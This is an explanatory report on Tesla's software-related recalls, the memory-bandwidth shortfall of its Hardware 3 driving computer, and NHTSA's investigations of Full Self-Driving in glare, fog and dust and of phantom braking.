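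By the 21 May filing, more than 99.92% of the cars had installed the correction, leaving at most about 175 without it. For owners whose update keeps failing, Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* recommends a service appointment. The chronology omits the date when release 2026.8.6 first reached customers, so nobody outside the company can work out how long people drove with the fault.

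A delayed image might be more dangerous when a neural network relies on it than when a driver does, because the driver can see that the screen is blank and can look over a shoulder, as Tesla suggests. A network needs another part of the system to detect that an image is missing or old. The filing covers only the images shown to the driver, not whether the driving software's images were also delayed.

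The short circuit, the false braking and the blank screen all happened while a car or a chip was starting up. Three recalls are too few to support a statistic, but a plausible explanation is that parts switch on one after another, and each may rely on another part that isn't ready yet. An update can change that order without affecting anything a driver would notice later in the journey, so an hour of test driving after a single start might miss the fault.

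### Worn memory

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-035* (2021) covers 134,951 Model S and Model X cars from 2012 to 2018. The computer behind their centre screen stores its files in flash memory rated for 3,000 cycles of writing and erasing. When the memory wears out, the computer can no longer keep its files intact. The screen may then fail, and the driver may lose the rearview image, the defroster settings and the turn signals.

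NHTSA opened an investigation in June 2020 and asked for a recall in January 2021. Tesla agreed to one but denied there was a defect. In a letter to the agency, *NHTSA Engineering Analysis 20-003* (2021), Tesla put reasonable use at 1.4 cycles a day. At that rate, 3,000 cycles last 2,143 days, or nearly six years. Tesla argued that a part isn't defective if it wears out when its makers expect it to, and that drivers could still operate the car safely. NHTSA thought the memory should last at least as long as the car, which by Tesla's reckoning was about twice the memory's expected life.

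Tesla has a point that wear isn't necessarily a defect, since nobody calls a car defective for needing new brake pads. But owners know that brake pads wear out, and few would expect a memory chip they can't see to do the same. Until Tesla added a warning in 2020, the first sign of a worn chip might have been a blank screen.

In the same letter, Tesla argued that it had been right not to file a recall for the updates it had already sent, since they did not address a safety defect. NHTSA raised much the same question with Tesla about Autopilot that October. The recall report has a section headed as a description of the defect, although Tesla, which wrote the report, did not believe there was one.

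The software updates reduced the effects of worn memory. With them, the rear image and exterior light controls kept working after the memory failed, and the defroster came on automatically. Most drivers also got a warning one to six months before the failure. Tesla told NHTSA that the updates had also increased the memory's expected life. If so, the software had been causing some of the wear through how often it wrote to the memory.

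Tesla considered the updates sufficient but also offered to replace the memory board with one with eight times the capacity. Tesla's *Recall Annual Report 21V035* (2026) lists 4,485 cars as remedied by the end of March 2021, 54,948 a year later and 117,716 by the end of 2025. After almost five years, 13% of the cars still had not been repaired. Tesla had warned that parts were short and that it would replace the most worn memory first. The delay was less dangerous because 88% of the cars already had the protective updates when the recall began.

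### Hot processors

Newer cars also had problems with the processor that runs the centre screen. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-296* (2022) covers 129,960 cars from 2021 and 2022 in which the processor might not cool enough while the car was fast charging or preparing to. The processor could then slow down or restart, making the screen lag or go blank. The driver could lose the rear camera image, the defroster settings and the control for choosing Drive or Reverse. Tesla estimated that 1% of the cars, or about 1,300, had the defect.

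Tesla discovered the problem on 23 December 2021, when a routine endurance test at high temperature showed that processors were slowing down to protect themselves, according to its *Chronology of Defect Determination* (2022). Eleven days later a service centre replaced an overheating processor from a customer's car, and engineers took it apart. They listed possible causes, built units in different configurations and ran each through the endurance test to see the effect of each cause. They also used temperature data from customers' cars to estimate how common the problem was. By 2 May 2022 there were 59 warranty claims and 59 field reports.

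This is close to the ideal way to diagnose a hardware fault, because a controlled experiment can separate causes that always occur together on the road. Tesla published none of the results. The chronology records that the company "confirmed the suspected root cause" on 21 April but does not identify the cause.

Tom's Hardware's *Tesla Soft-Recalls 130,000 Cars Due to Overheating Ryzen APUs* suggests that the processor overheats because most of the cooling goes to the battery during fast charging. The magazine suspected that the battery and processor share a liquid cooling loop. This explanation would fit the remedy, an update that manages the processor's temperature better. But it is a guess from outside Tesla, and poor contact between the chip and its cooler could produce the same symptoms.

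Because this remedy needed no parts, it reached cars much faster than the new memory boards did. According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-296* (2024), 116,901 cars had it by July 2022, less than three months after its release, and 129,797 had it two years later. But if the cause was weak cooling, the cooling is still weak, and the car's safety now depends on every later software release managing the heat equally well.

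### Heavy steering

The 2025 steering recall is especially useful because NHTSA had already published its own account of the complaints. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025) covers 376,241 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2023. In cars running software older than release 2023.38.4, excess voltage could damage the components that drive the power-steering motor. According to Tesla, power assistance continues while the car is moving, and a warning appears. Once the car stops, assistance may cut out and stay off when it moves again. The driver can still steer, but with more effort.

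Tesla estimated that 1% of the cars, about 3,760, had the steering defect. By 10 January 2025 it had identified 3,012 warranty claims and 570 field reports that were or might be related. The warranty claims equal 80% of the estimated number of defective cars, compared with less than a fifth for the short circuits. The steering claims had been building up for well over a year, which may explain much of the difference.

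NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which opened the second stage of the agency's investigation, reports 2,388 complaints, or 2,191 without duplicates. Almost all of the 2,191 involved two types of steering rack, both of which Tesla later listed in its recall. Among complaints that gave a speed, only about a third of the failures happened at start-up or below 5 miles per hour. Half of the drivers interviewed about failures above that speed said they couldn't turn the wheel, at speeds of up to 75 miles per hour. One driver couldn't complete a right turn and hit another vehicle. More than 50 cars allegedly needed towing.

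Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes "related to the condition", even though it had inspected the crashed car with NHTSA. Both can be true, because Tesla defined the condition as damage that leads to a loss of assistance once the car has stopped, which excludes a steering failure in the middle of a turn. NHTSA was also reporting allegations, and a frightened driver may well describe very heavy steering as locked. Still, whether the number of crashes is zero or one depends on the definition of the condition, which Tesla chose in the filing.

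Tesla began sending out the corrected software on 19 October 2023, while NHTSA was investigating, but did not file a recall. In December 2023 a regulator outside the United States, which Tesla doesn't identify, opened its own inquiry. It eventually concluded that losing steering assistance at a standstill called for a recall, because the heavier steering could surprise a driver. In January 2025, 15 months after the software fix, Tesla agreed to recall the cars in every affected market. Tesla's *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* says the company was not responding to NHTSA's investigation.

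NHTSA closed that investigation on 25 June 2026, according to its *Closing Resume* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the agency cited the recall as its reason. If Tesla's account is right, American owners have a public record of the defect largely because of a foreign regulator.

By April 2026, Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) counted 375,713 of the cars as remedied, or 99.9%. The remedy is software that prevents the damage but can't restore a board that the voltage has already ruined. Several owners had told NHTSA that restarting the car helped for a while, but that the trouble came back until someone replaced the steering rack. Tesla included new computers in the recall for the short circuits, but for the steering it offered only the update and noted that the cars were still under warranty.

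### How far to trust a filing

When Tesla reports that a certain software release on a certain computer caused a problem, the problem probably existed, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent a fault that it must then fix for free. The dates, part numbers and release numbers are also specific enough for NHTSA to check. The filings are weaker evidence of why something failed, how often it failed and how serious the failure was, because the company chooses what to disclose on those points.

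Tesla left the form's field for the cause blank in four of these six reports. Some of the missing information appears elsewhere. For example, the chronology of the short-circuit recall mentions the cold and the combination of software and hardware. For the delayed rear image, Tesla mentions only "a certain software configuration", and it is uncertain which unit received the images late. *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla's letter to owners of those cars, uses MCU to mean microcontroller unit, but the 2021 letter about worn memory used it to mean media control unit, the computer behind the centre screen.

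The law also influences what a manufacturer describes. The short circuit could disable a whole computer, but Tesla's report mentions only the rear camera. According to Electrek, this is because the missing camera puts the car in breach of a federal standard. That explanation is sensible, and Tesla may have met its legal duty in full. But a researcher searching the filings for driver-assistance failures would miss this one, and someone counting recalls by their official subject would count it as a camera recall.

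The estimated percentage of cars with the defect is hard to compare between filings. Tesla gave 100% for the false braking because every car had the faulty release, although only 39 customers had reported anything. It gave 2% for the short circuit, although every car in that recall had one of the computers in question and the older software. Tesla seems to have counted cars at risk in the first case and damaged cars in the second. The filings don't support using these percentages as failure rates, which would make the false braking 50 times as common as the short circuit.

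The filings are also not a representative sample of such failures, because an intermittent fault that makes a network slightly worse at judging distance may never lead to a recall. Outsiders can also wrongly blame the electronics. Lee-Jones (2026) reported in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* on 5 December that the agency had turned down a request to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. The agency found no evidence that the alleged flaw in the electronics had caused the incidents it reviewed.

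The table below lists the causes and triggers that Tesla gave anywhere in its filings, including the chronologies. All six remedies include new software. Two also include new parts, one because the hardware had already burned out and the other because it was bound to wear out.

| Recall | Cause | Trigger | Remedy | Cause field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25V-002, short circuit | Certain computers combined with older software | Powering up, especially in the cold | New power-up sequence, and a new computer if an alert indicated a short | Blank |
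| 21V-846, false braking | An update that broke communication between two chips | Waking from Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode | Corrected release | Filled in |
| 26V283, late rear image | An update that delayed camera images on HW3 cars | Powering up | Corrected release | Blank |
| 21V-035, worn memory | Flash memory with a limited number of write cycles | Years of normal use | Updates that preserve key functions, and a new memory board | Filled in |
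| 22V-296, hot processor | Too little cooling for the screen's processor | Fast charging, or preparing for it | Software that manages the temperature better | Blank |
| 25V-092, heavy steering | Steering electronics exposed to too high a voltage under older software | The excess voltage, with assistance lost once the car stops | Software that prevents the excess voltage | Blank |

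## Tesla's Hardware 3 computer and newer driving models

New software was part of the remedy in all six of those recalls. According to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about four million older Teslas have a driving computer, Hardware 3 (HW3), with a flaw in its chip. A software update can't change a chip's circuits, so these cars run a reduced driving model while newer Teslas run better software.

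### How HW3 became the limit

In 2016 Tesla told buyers that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware" (Electrek, 2026). It sold its Full Self-Driving package (FSD) on that basis for years, at up to $15,000. The computer in the 2016 cars proved too weak, and Tesla replaced it with HW3 (Electrek, 2025). So when HW3 also proved too weak, owners had some reason to expect another new computer.

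For a while HW3 also held back newer cars. Its successor, Hardware 4, which Tesla calls AI4, arrived in 2023. In 2024 autoevolution described it as three to eight times as powerful as HW3, but Tesla was still making it imitate HW3 to run the older computer's software. The company was still preparing its first model for Hardware 4 alone. Once Tesla began using Hardware 4's full capacity, HW3 couldn't keep up.

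Musk only gradually conceded that HW3 could not manage unsupervised driving, with nobody watching the road. When asked in October 2024 whether it could, he said "We are not 100% sure", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk finally admits Tesla's HW3 might not support full self-driving*. By January 2025 he accepted that Tesla would have to replace the computers, as Electrek's *Elon Musk finally admits that Tesla will have to replace its HW3* reported. That October the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, partly took this back, saying "We've not completely given up on hardware 3." In April 2026 Musk told investors that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" and that "memory bandwidth is the choke point", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026).

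### Why memory speed limits a driving model

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from its memory each second. A large model's weights don't fit inside the processor, so the processor has to fetch them again for every new set of camera images. If the weights arrive too slowly, the processor has to wait for them, however fast it can calculate.

In 2019 Tesla announced a bandwidth of 68 gigabytes a second for each HW3 chip, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). The figure for Hardware 4 is 224 gigabytes a second. Electrek estimates that HW3 actually achieves about 28. If a car runs its control loop 20 times a second, a chip can read at most one-twentieth of these amounts in each cycle.

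| Computer | Bandwidth per chip (gigabytes a second) | Most data per cycle (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| HW3, as Tesla announced it | 68 | 3.4 |
| HW3, as Electrek estimates it | 28 | 1.4 |
| Hardware 4 | 224 | 11.2 |

If each weight takes up one byte, the estimate cuts the largest model that fits on HW3 from 3.4 billion weights to 1.4 billion. Both figures are upper limits, because images and intermediate results need bandwidth too. Tesla's own loop may also run at a different rate. A model built for the announced speed would still run on the slower chip, but it would run late, because reading 3.4 gigabytes would take 121 milliseconds instead of 50. At motorway speed, the car travels another two metres in the extra time.

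Engineers can make a model fit by training one with fewer weights or by storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte. They can also shrink the images, give the network fewer past images, or run it less often. All of these changes have drawbacks. Smaller images lose distant objects first, a network with fewer past images may lose track of a cyclist who has gone behind a van, and one that runs less often reacts later. WinFuture describes FSD v14 Lite, the version for HW3 cars, as stripped-down, which could mean any of these changes.

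Shrinking a driving model to fit Hardware 3 makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Suppose v14 Lite misses an obstacle that the full v14 would have seen. When engineers replay the recording on a trusted computer, v14 Lite misses the obstacle again, which suggests the fault is in its weights. But the weights are worse only because the model had to run on a slower chip, and the engineers won't discover this unless they also run the full v14 on the same recording. Tesla can do that, but owners and outside researchers can't.

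### What Musk admitted in December

At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December 2026, an owner asked about HW3's low memory bandwidth, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). Musk replied that the effective bandwidth was about an eighth of Hardware 4's, although Tesla had designed it to be a third. He blamed third-party intellectual property in the chip's network controller, probably a ready-made circuit design that Tesla had licensed. He didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the problem.

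Musk more likely used "network controller" to mean the circuits that carry data between the memory and the processors than a part that connects the car to the internet. A fault in the internet connection wouldn't slow down the memory.

The reports differ on how directly Musk admitted a hardware fault. 凤凰网 quotes him, in Chinese, as saying that the problem was like a hardware defect. In WinFuture's headline, he admits a chip defect outright, and Wietlisbach (2026), in *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu*, calls this the first time Musk has acknowledged a hardware fault in these cars. TecStudio's *Musk admite falha no hardware HW3* (2026) also reports that the effective bandwidth is lower than Tesla advertised. The agreement among these reports counts for less because WinFuture, at least, took Musk's words from Electrek.

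Musk had already told investors in April that HW3 had "only one eighth of the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4", which a listener could have taken for ordinary progress between two generations of chip. With the admission, listeners also learned that Tesla had intended a much smaller gap, which makes HW3's low bandwidth a systematic fault.

Tesla's announced figures differ by a factor of 3.3, which is close to the intended gap. An eighth of 224 is 28, or 41% of the bandwidth Tesla announced for HW3, but the 28 comes from a rounded ratio, not a measurement. Chips rarely reach their announced bandwidth in practice, so if Musk was comparing the speeds both computers actually achieve, HW3's would be lower than 28.

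Blaming a supplier doesn't explain much, because Tesla led the design of HW3 and measuring memory bandwidth is a routine test. Tesla's engineers have spent years fitting software onto this chip, so it would be surprising if they had only recently noticed that more than half of the bandwidth was missing. This is a guess, but Tesla could settle it by saying when it found the shortfall.

### What owners saw in August

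By August 2026, some HW3 owners were driving with v14 Lite. *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) reports one owner's account of a car running version 14.1 Lite that drove over a log at 32 miles per hour without stopping. Lambert saw this as one of several mounting problems with HW3 cars. Heat seems to be another, since the label on an August image in his later article, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026), refers to HW3 overheating with v14 Lite.

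If the owner's account is right, the car failed badly, but the full v14 might have driven over the log too. The only way to tell whether reducing the model caused the failure is to give both models the same images.

Overheating would be a different problem, because a hot chip may slow down to protect itself. A model that barely finishes each cycle in time on a cool chip would then run late on a hot one, or the computer might freeze. That would be an interaction failure, since a smaller model on the same hot chip would still finish in time. Tesla could check this by driving the same cars on hot days with v14 Lite and with the previous release, and recording the chip's temperature and how long each cycle takes.

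Owners' reports can't show how common either problem is, because people are much more likely to post a video of a frightening drive than an uneventful one. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 HW3 owners bought FSD. With that many cars, a dozen alarming videos could come from a fairly safe system or a dangerous one. Investigators can still use the videos to decide what to look for.

### Whether the flaw endangers anyone

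If Tesla makes the driving model small enough, a slow chip can still produce driving plans on time, and the driver still has to watch the road. The chip would be dangerous only if the smaller model detected less or if heat delayed the plans.

Tesla's newer software, FSD v15, runs only on Hardware 4 so far. WinFuture reports that it should recognise hazards better and need fewer interventions in critical situations, so HW3 owners are probably missing out on a safety improvement. Nearly all older cars, of any make, lack newer safety improvements, and that alone doesn't make them defective. It would be more useful to compare how often drivers have to intervene with v14 Lite and with the release it replaced, in the same cars on similar roads. If drivers intervene more often with v14 Lite, Tesla introduced a safety problem with the update. If they intervene less often, the flaw has deprived HW3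 owners of some extra safety but hasn't made their cars more dangerous than before.

Neither 凤凰网 nor WinFuture mentions a recall or an NHTSA investigation of the bandwidth flaw. This is weak evidence that there is none, because both reports appeared within three days of the meeting. The recall of HW3 cars earlier in 2026, 26V283, addressed an update that had delayed rear-view images.

Musk's admission doesn't oblige Tesla to file a recall either, because the law requires one only for a defect that affects safety. In 2021 Tesla disputed that the worn memory was a defect, and it would probably also dispute that HW3 is defective, since the chip presumably works as well now as when it was new.

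### Whether the cars are less than Tesla promised

HW3 cars can't do what Tesla promised, and Musk has said so. It is less clear how much of this is due to the flaw, because HW3 might well have fallen short without it. At its intended speed, HW3 would still have had less than a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth, and Hardware 4 cars don't yet drive their owners unsupervised. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that unsupervised driving would come with v15 "somewhere around Q2 next year". Musk puts the HW3 board at about 4% of the performance of an H100, a chip used in data centres.

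The flaw may matter more in court than on the road. Tesla used to say that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected, which it could defend as an honest but mistaken forecast. WinFuture points out that a hardware defect may be treated differently. Tesla would find it harder to defend selling a chip that never reached its announced bandwidth, particularly if the company knew this while it was still selling the cars. Under either explanation, a buyer who paid $15,000 still has to supervise the car.

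Hardware 4 could run into a similar limit. Electrek (2026) raised this possibility in April, when Tesla was planning a version with twice the memory. ArenaEV's *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD* (2026) reports an increase from 16 to 32 gigabytes per chip. Owners who trade in an HW3 car are therefore relying on a second promise about future software. They have better evidence this time, since Elluswamy says Tesla's robotaxis already run the software that customers will get.

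### What Tesla offers and what owners want

In April Musk offered to let FSD buyers either trade in their car at a discount for one with Hardware 4 or have a new computer installed in their current car. He said Tesla would set up small factories in cities to replace the computers. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* noted that the company gave no timeline, cost or conditions for the trade-in. In July Musk said AI5, a future chip that might suit the older cars, would go first into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

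Before Tesla's October earnings call, shareholders voted on the questions they wanted answered. The fifth most popular, backed by 652,900 shares, was when HW3 owners would learn whether they could have a free upgrade. Tesla answered nine questions, including at least two that ranked lower, but not that one. According to Lambert, nobody mentioned HW3 during the call. Tesla may not have had a plan to announce, but Musk had accepted 21 months earlier that the computers needed replacing.

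At the December meeting, Musk said yes to letting HW3 owners move their FSD package to a new Tesla and giving them a discount. He didn't give the size of the discount or a starting date. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, noted that his answer was a single word and that Tesla's website still said the transfer programme had ended on 31 March.

Musk announced no replacement computers at the meeting, and it isn't clear which chip Tesla would use in them. WinFuture reports that the company has apparently cancelled AI4.5, the most likely candidate, because of memory bandwidth problems. AI5 and AI6 currently use so much power that they could shorten a car's range, and Musk mentioned them only as possible upgrades for newer cars.

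Owners have filed class actions in the United States, China and Australia, according to Electrek. The American suits allege years of misrepresentation. Complaints present only the plaintiffs' side, and a judge may reject much of it.

News.at's *Österreichische Anwälte wollen Tesla klagen* (2026) reported that two law firms in Austria, acting for hundreds of owners, were still preparing their suit on 20 November. They plan to claim under warranty, for damages, and on the ground that the buyers entered the contract under a mistake. The firms say that Tesla's Austrian company has refused to fix the problem. They also think that people who never bought FSD may have a claim, since Tesla advertised all of these cars as having the hardware for full autonomy. Tesla could not be reached for comment. A separate group organised in the Netherlands, with about 9,500 verified members from 42 countries,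 is also preparing legal action. It wants Tesla to refund the price of FSD and compensate owners for their cars' lost value.

If the flaw turned out to be a safety defect, Tesla would owe American owners a free remedy whether or not they had bought FSD. But the remedy might be only another update, such as one that returned the cars to an older release or restricted where FSD works. Such an update could make the cars safer but leave FSD buyers with even less of what they paid for.

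If the cars are merely less capable than promised, what Tesla owes depends on contracts, consumer law and what each buyer was told. Refunding 300,000 packages at the top price would cost $4.5 billion. The actual cost would be lower because many buyers paid less, although compensation for lost value could raise it. A transfer and a discount would cost Tesla far less, but would be worth nothing to an owner who doesn't want to buy another Tesla. A new computer would come closest to what Tesla promised, if it could run the unsupervised software.

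## The US investigation of Tesla cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD software handles low sun, fog and airborne dust, and the case is still open. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and a faster computer would not help when these conditions hide the road from them. Tesla also used to fit a radar but removed it in 2021, so the investigation has also become a dispute about which part of the car is defective.

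### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation, PE24031, into an estimated 2,410,002 cars. The investigation followed four crashes, one of them fatal, that Tesla had reported under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving driving automation. According to InsideEVs, the fatal crash occurred in November 2023, when a 2021 Model Y hit a Toyota SUV parked beside a highway, and the SUV then struck and killed a person in front of it. NHTSA says the Tesla itself struck the pedestrian.

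In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA at first defined the alleged defect broadly, as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". The definition excluded conditions that a car can deal with itself, such as ordinary rain (with wipers) or darkness (with headlights).

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's opening document for the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It narrows the alleged defect to FSD's degradation detection, the function that should detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

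In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this detector failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted only just before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because an earlier warning can still come too late. If Tesla expected the update to make no difference in the other six, that is probably the best public support for NHTSA's concern that the detector is inadequate "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released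 the update or which cars had it. The agency also planned to study six more recent incidents.

### The July 2026 questions

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks about conditions in which FSD hands control to the driver. It asks how long the system takes to recognise such a condition after it first comes into view, how long the system then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

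These intervals can determine whether a driver stops in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when dust hides a stopped truck 120 metres ahead. If the car warns the driver at once and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, 75 metres remain for braking. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 64 metres, so the car stops in time. But if the detector takes one second to recognise the dust and the alert takes another half second, the driver starts braking with only 30 metres left and hits the truck at about 22 metres per second (49 miles per hour). Tesla would need to know which of the two delays to shorten, because a slow detector and a slow alert need different fixes.

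NHTSA also asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures their relative speed, in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. The request covers the sensors Tesla has used since 2020, which should include the old radar. If Tesla has these figures, NHTSA could directly compare cameras alone with cameras plus radar.

The document that closed the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), notes that Tesla announced a capability it calls "direct photon count" on an April 2025 earnings call, describing it as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives something close to the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. That could help, because processing can turn a bright patch uniformly white even though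 the raw readings still differ slightly. It can't help where the sensor has reached its maximum reading, and it should help less in fog, which scatters the light before it reaches the lens.

NHTSA wants to know which hardware versions use photon counting, which could use it and how its performance differs between them. If HW3 can't run the new processing, Tesla would need some other remedy for the older cars in a recall.

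The detector seems to be a trained model itself. NHTSA asked about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requested the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold that triggers the detector, and counts of its misses and false alarms. The detector's weights could therefore be faulty even if the driving model's are sound.

The remaining questions are mostly about the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to see any evidence behind that decision. The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. Drivers who believe such a statement have less reason to take over when they see fog.

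### Tesla's replies

Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's information request. At Tesla's request, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and a Tesla document about radar (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers on time intervals, sensor performance, the change to the alert and the detector's error counts were still due in August. By early December NHTSA had apparently neither closed the case nor sought a recall, and none of the answers seems to be public. NHTSA aims to finish this stage within 18 months, by September 2027, but the first stage took 17 months instead of the planned eight.

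The public may never see Tesla's answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla's request covered an entire later reply, so there is no public version. Tesla made similar requests for data on 22 crash reports in its December *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and on eight more in its March *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

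Tesla's argument is reasonable for the detector's design but much less convincing for data such as the number of seconds between an alert and a crash, which a competitor could hardly use. Outsiders know Tesla's evidence mainly through a few sentences in NHTSA's summaries.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, which give an object's distance and relative speed directly. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and sun glare doesn't blind a radar. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Automotive Dive notes that developers of automated driving typically use both alongside cameras.

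Different kinds of sensor fail for different reasons, which is the argument for using more than one kind. Low sun can blind every forward camera at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts, so a second camera beside the first adds little protection.

Tesla removed the forward radar in May 2021. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Musk argues that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone are therefore safer than cameras with radar. Combining the two does create a real problem, because an ordinary car radar gives a coarse picture in which a bridge or a metal sign can resemble an obstacle. If the software follows the radar whenever the two sensors disagree, the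 car will sometimes brake unnecessarily, but the radar is useless if the software always follows the camera.

Supporters of cameras also point out that people drive with their eyes. But people can lower a sun visor or move their heads, and they still crash in fog.

Musk conceded in private messages to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars are now widely available. If so, the disagreement is mostly about whether today's radars prevent more errors than they cause, which can be tested.

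Tesla may have done some of those tests. During the first stage, it gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has since asked for everything related to it, because it appears "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Electrek, guessing from the title, thinks the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss. NHTSA's interest carries more weight because the agency has the document. Even if Electrek is right, a list of cases in which radar helped would not show whether radar helps overall without the cases in which it caused false braking.

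The old radar also might not have prevented the fatal crash. Software for ordinary radars often ignores echoes from stationary objects because roads are full of harmless ones, and InsideEVs reported that the SUV was parked.

### Where the defect lies and what would fix it

The crashes could have happened because the car lacked a radar, because the driving model missed something in the images, because the detector didn't register that the cameras were failing, or because the driver got a poor warning. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

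| Where the defect lies | Evidence that would point there | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing radar | The images hold no trace of the vehicle ahead, but a radar would have detected it | Install a radar and software that can use it, or disable FSD in poor visibility | New parts are slow and expensive, and disabling FSD takes away something owners paid for |
| Driving model | A trace of the vehicle survives in the images | Retrain the model, or give it rawer camera data | Older computers may not be able to run it |
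| Detector | The images are plainly degraded, but the detector doesn't trigger | Retrain the detector or lower its threshold | More false alarms |
| Warning | The detector triggers in time, but the driver doesn't react | Alert earlier, and restore the chime and the red colour | Drivers learn to ignore frequent alerts |

Tesla could test much of this by replaying its recordings. If the images contain no trace of the vehicle that FSD missed, the failure is a functional insufficiency, as in the earlier sun glare example.

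From what NHTSA has published, the detector is the most likely place for a legal defect. A chime would have helped little in a crash where the alert came only just before impact. The driving model or the missing radar must also have contributed wherever FSD lost sight of the vehicle ahead, but because a driver has to supervise FSD, Tesla can argue that the car is allowed to have blind spots as long as it warns the driver in time. Several diagnoses can be right about the same crash, since it happens only if the car misses the obstacle and the driver fails to take over.

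NHTSA's narrower definition makes a software recall more likely. Tesla could satisfy it with an over-the-air update that provides a better detector and a louder alert, even if the car still saw no better in fog. That might be an adequate repair for a supervised car, provided the driver can see better than the cameras, which may not be the case in thick fog.

A driver warning is not a remedy for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked how Tesla's robotaxis would stay safe in glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, and whether they would act differently if these conditions began during a ride. A driverless car whose cameras can't detect the road clearly has to slow down or stop, and stopping can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that were stationary in live traffic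 lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public can't tell whether poor visibility was a factor.

### Phantom braking

Teslas have also had the opposite problem, braking when nothing is there. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into this, PE22-002, covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

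Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on 2 July, the same date as the 24 questions about poor visibility. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports to Tesla, or 25,900 in total after removing duplicates. Nobody had identified a collision. NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

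Complaints had also fallen steeply, to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Just before these figures, NHTSA mentions two updates from February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected braking, but it does not attribute the fall to them.

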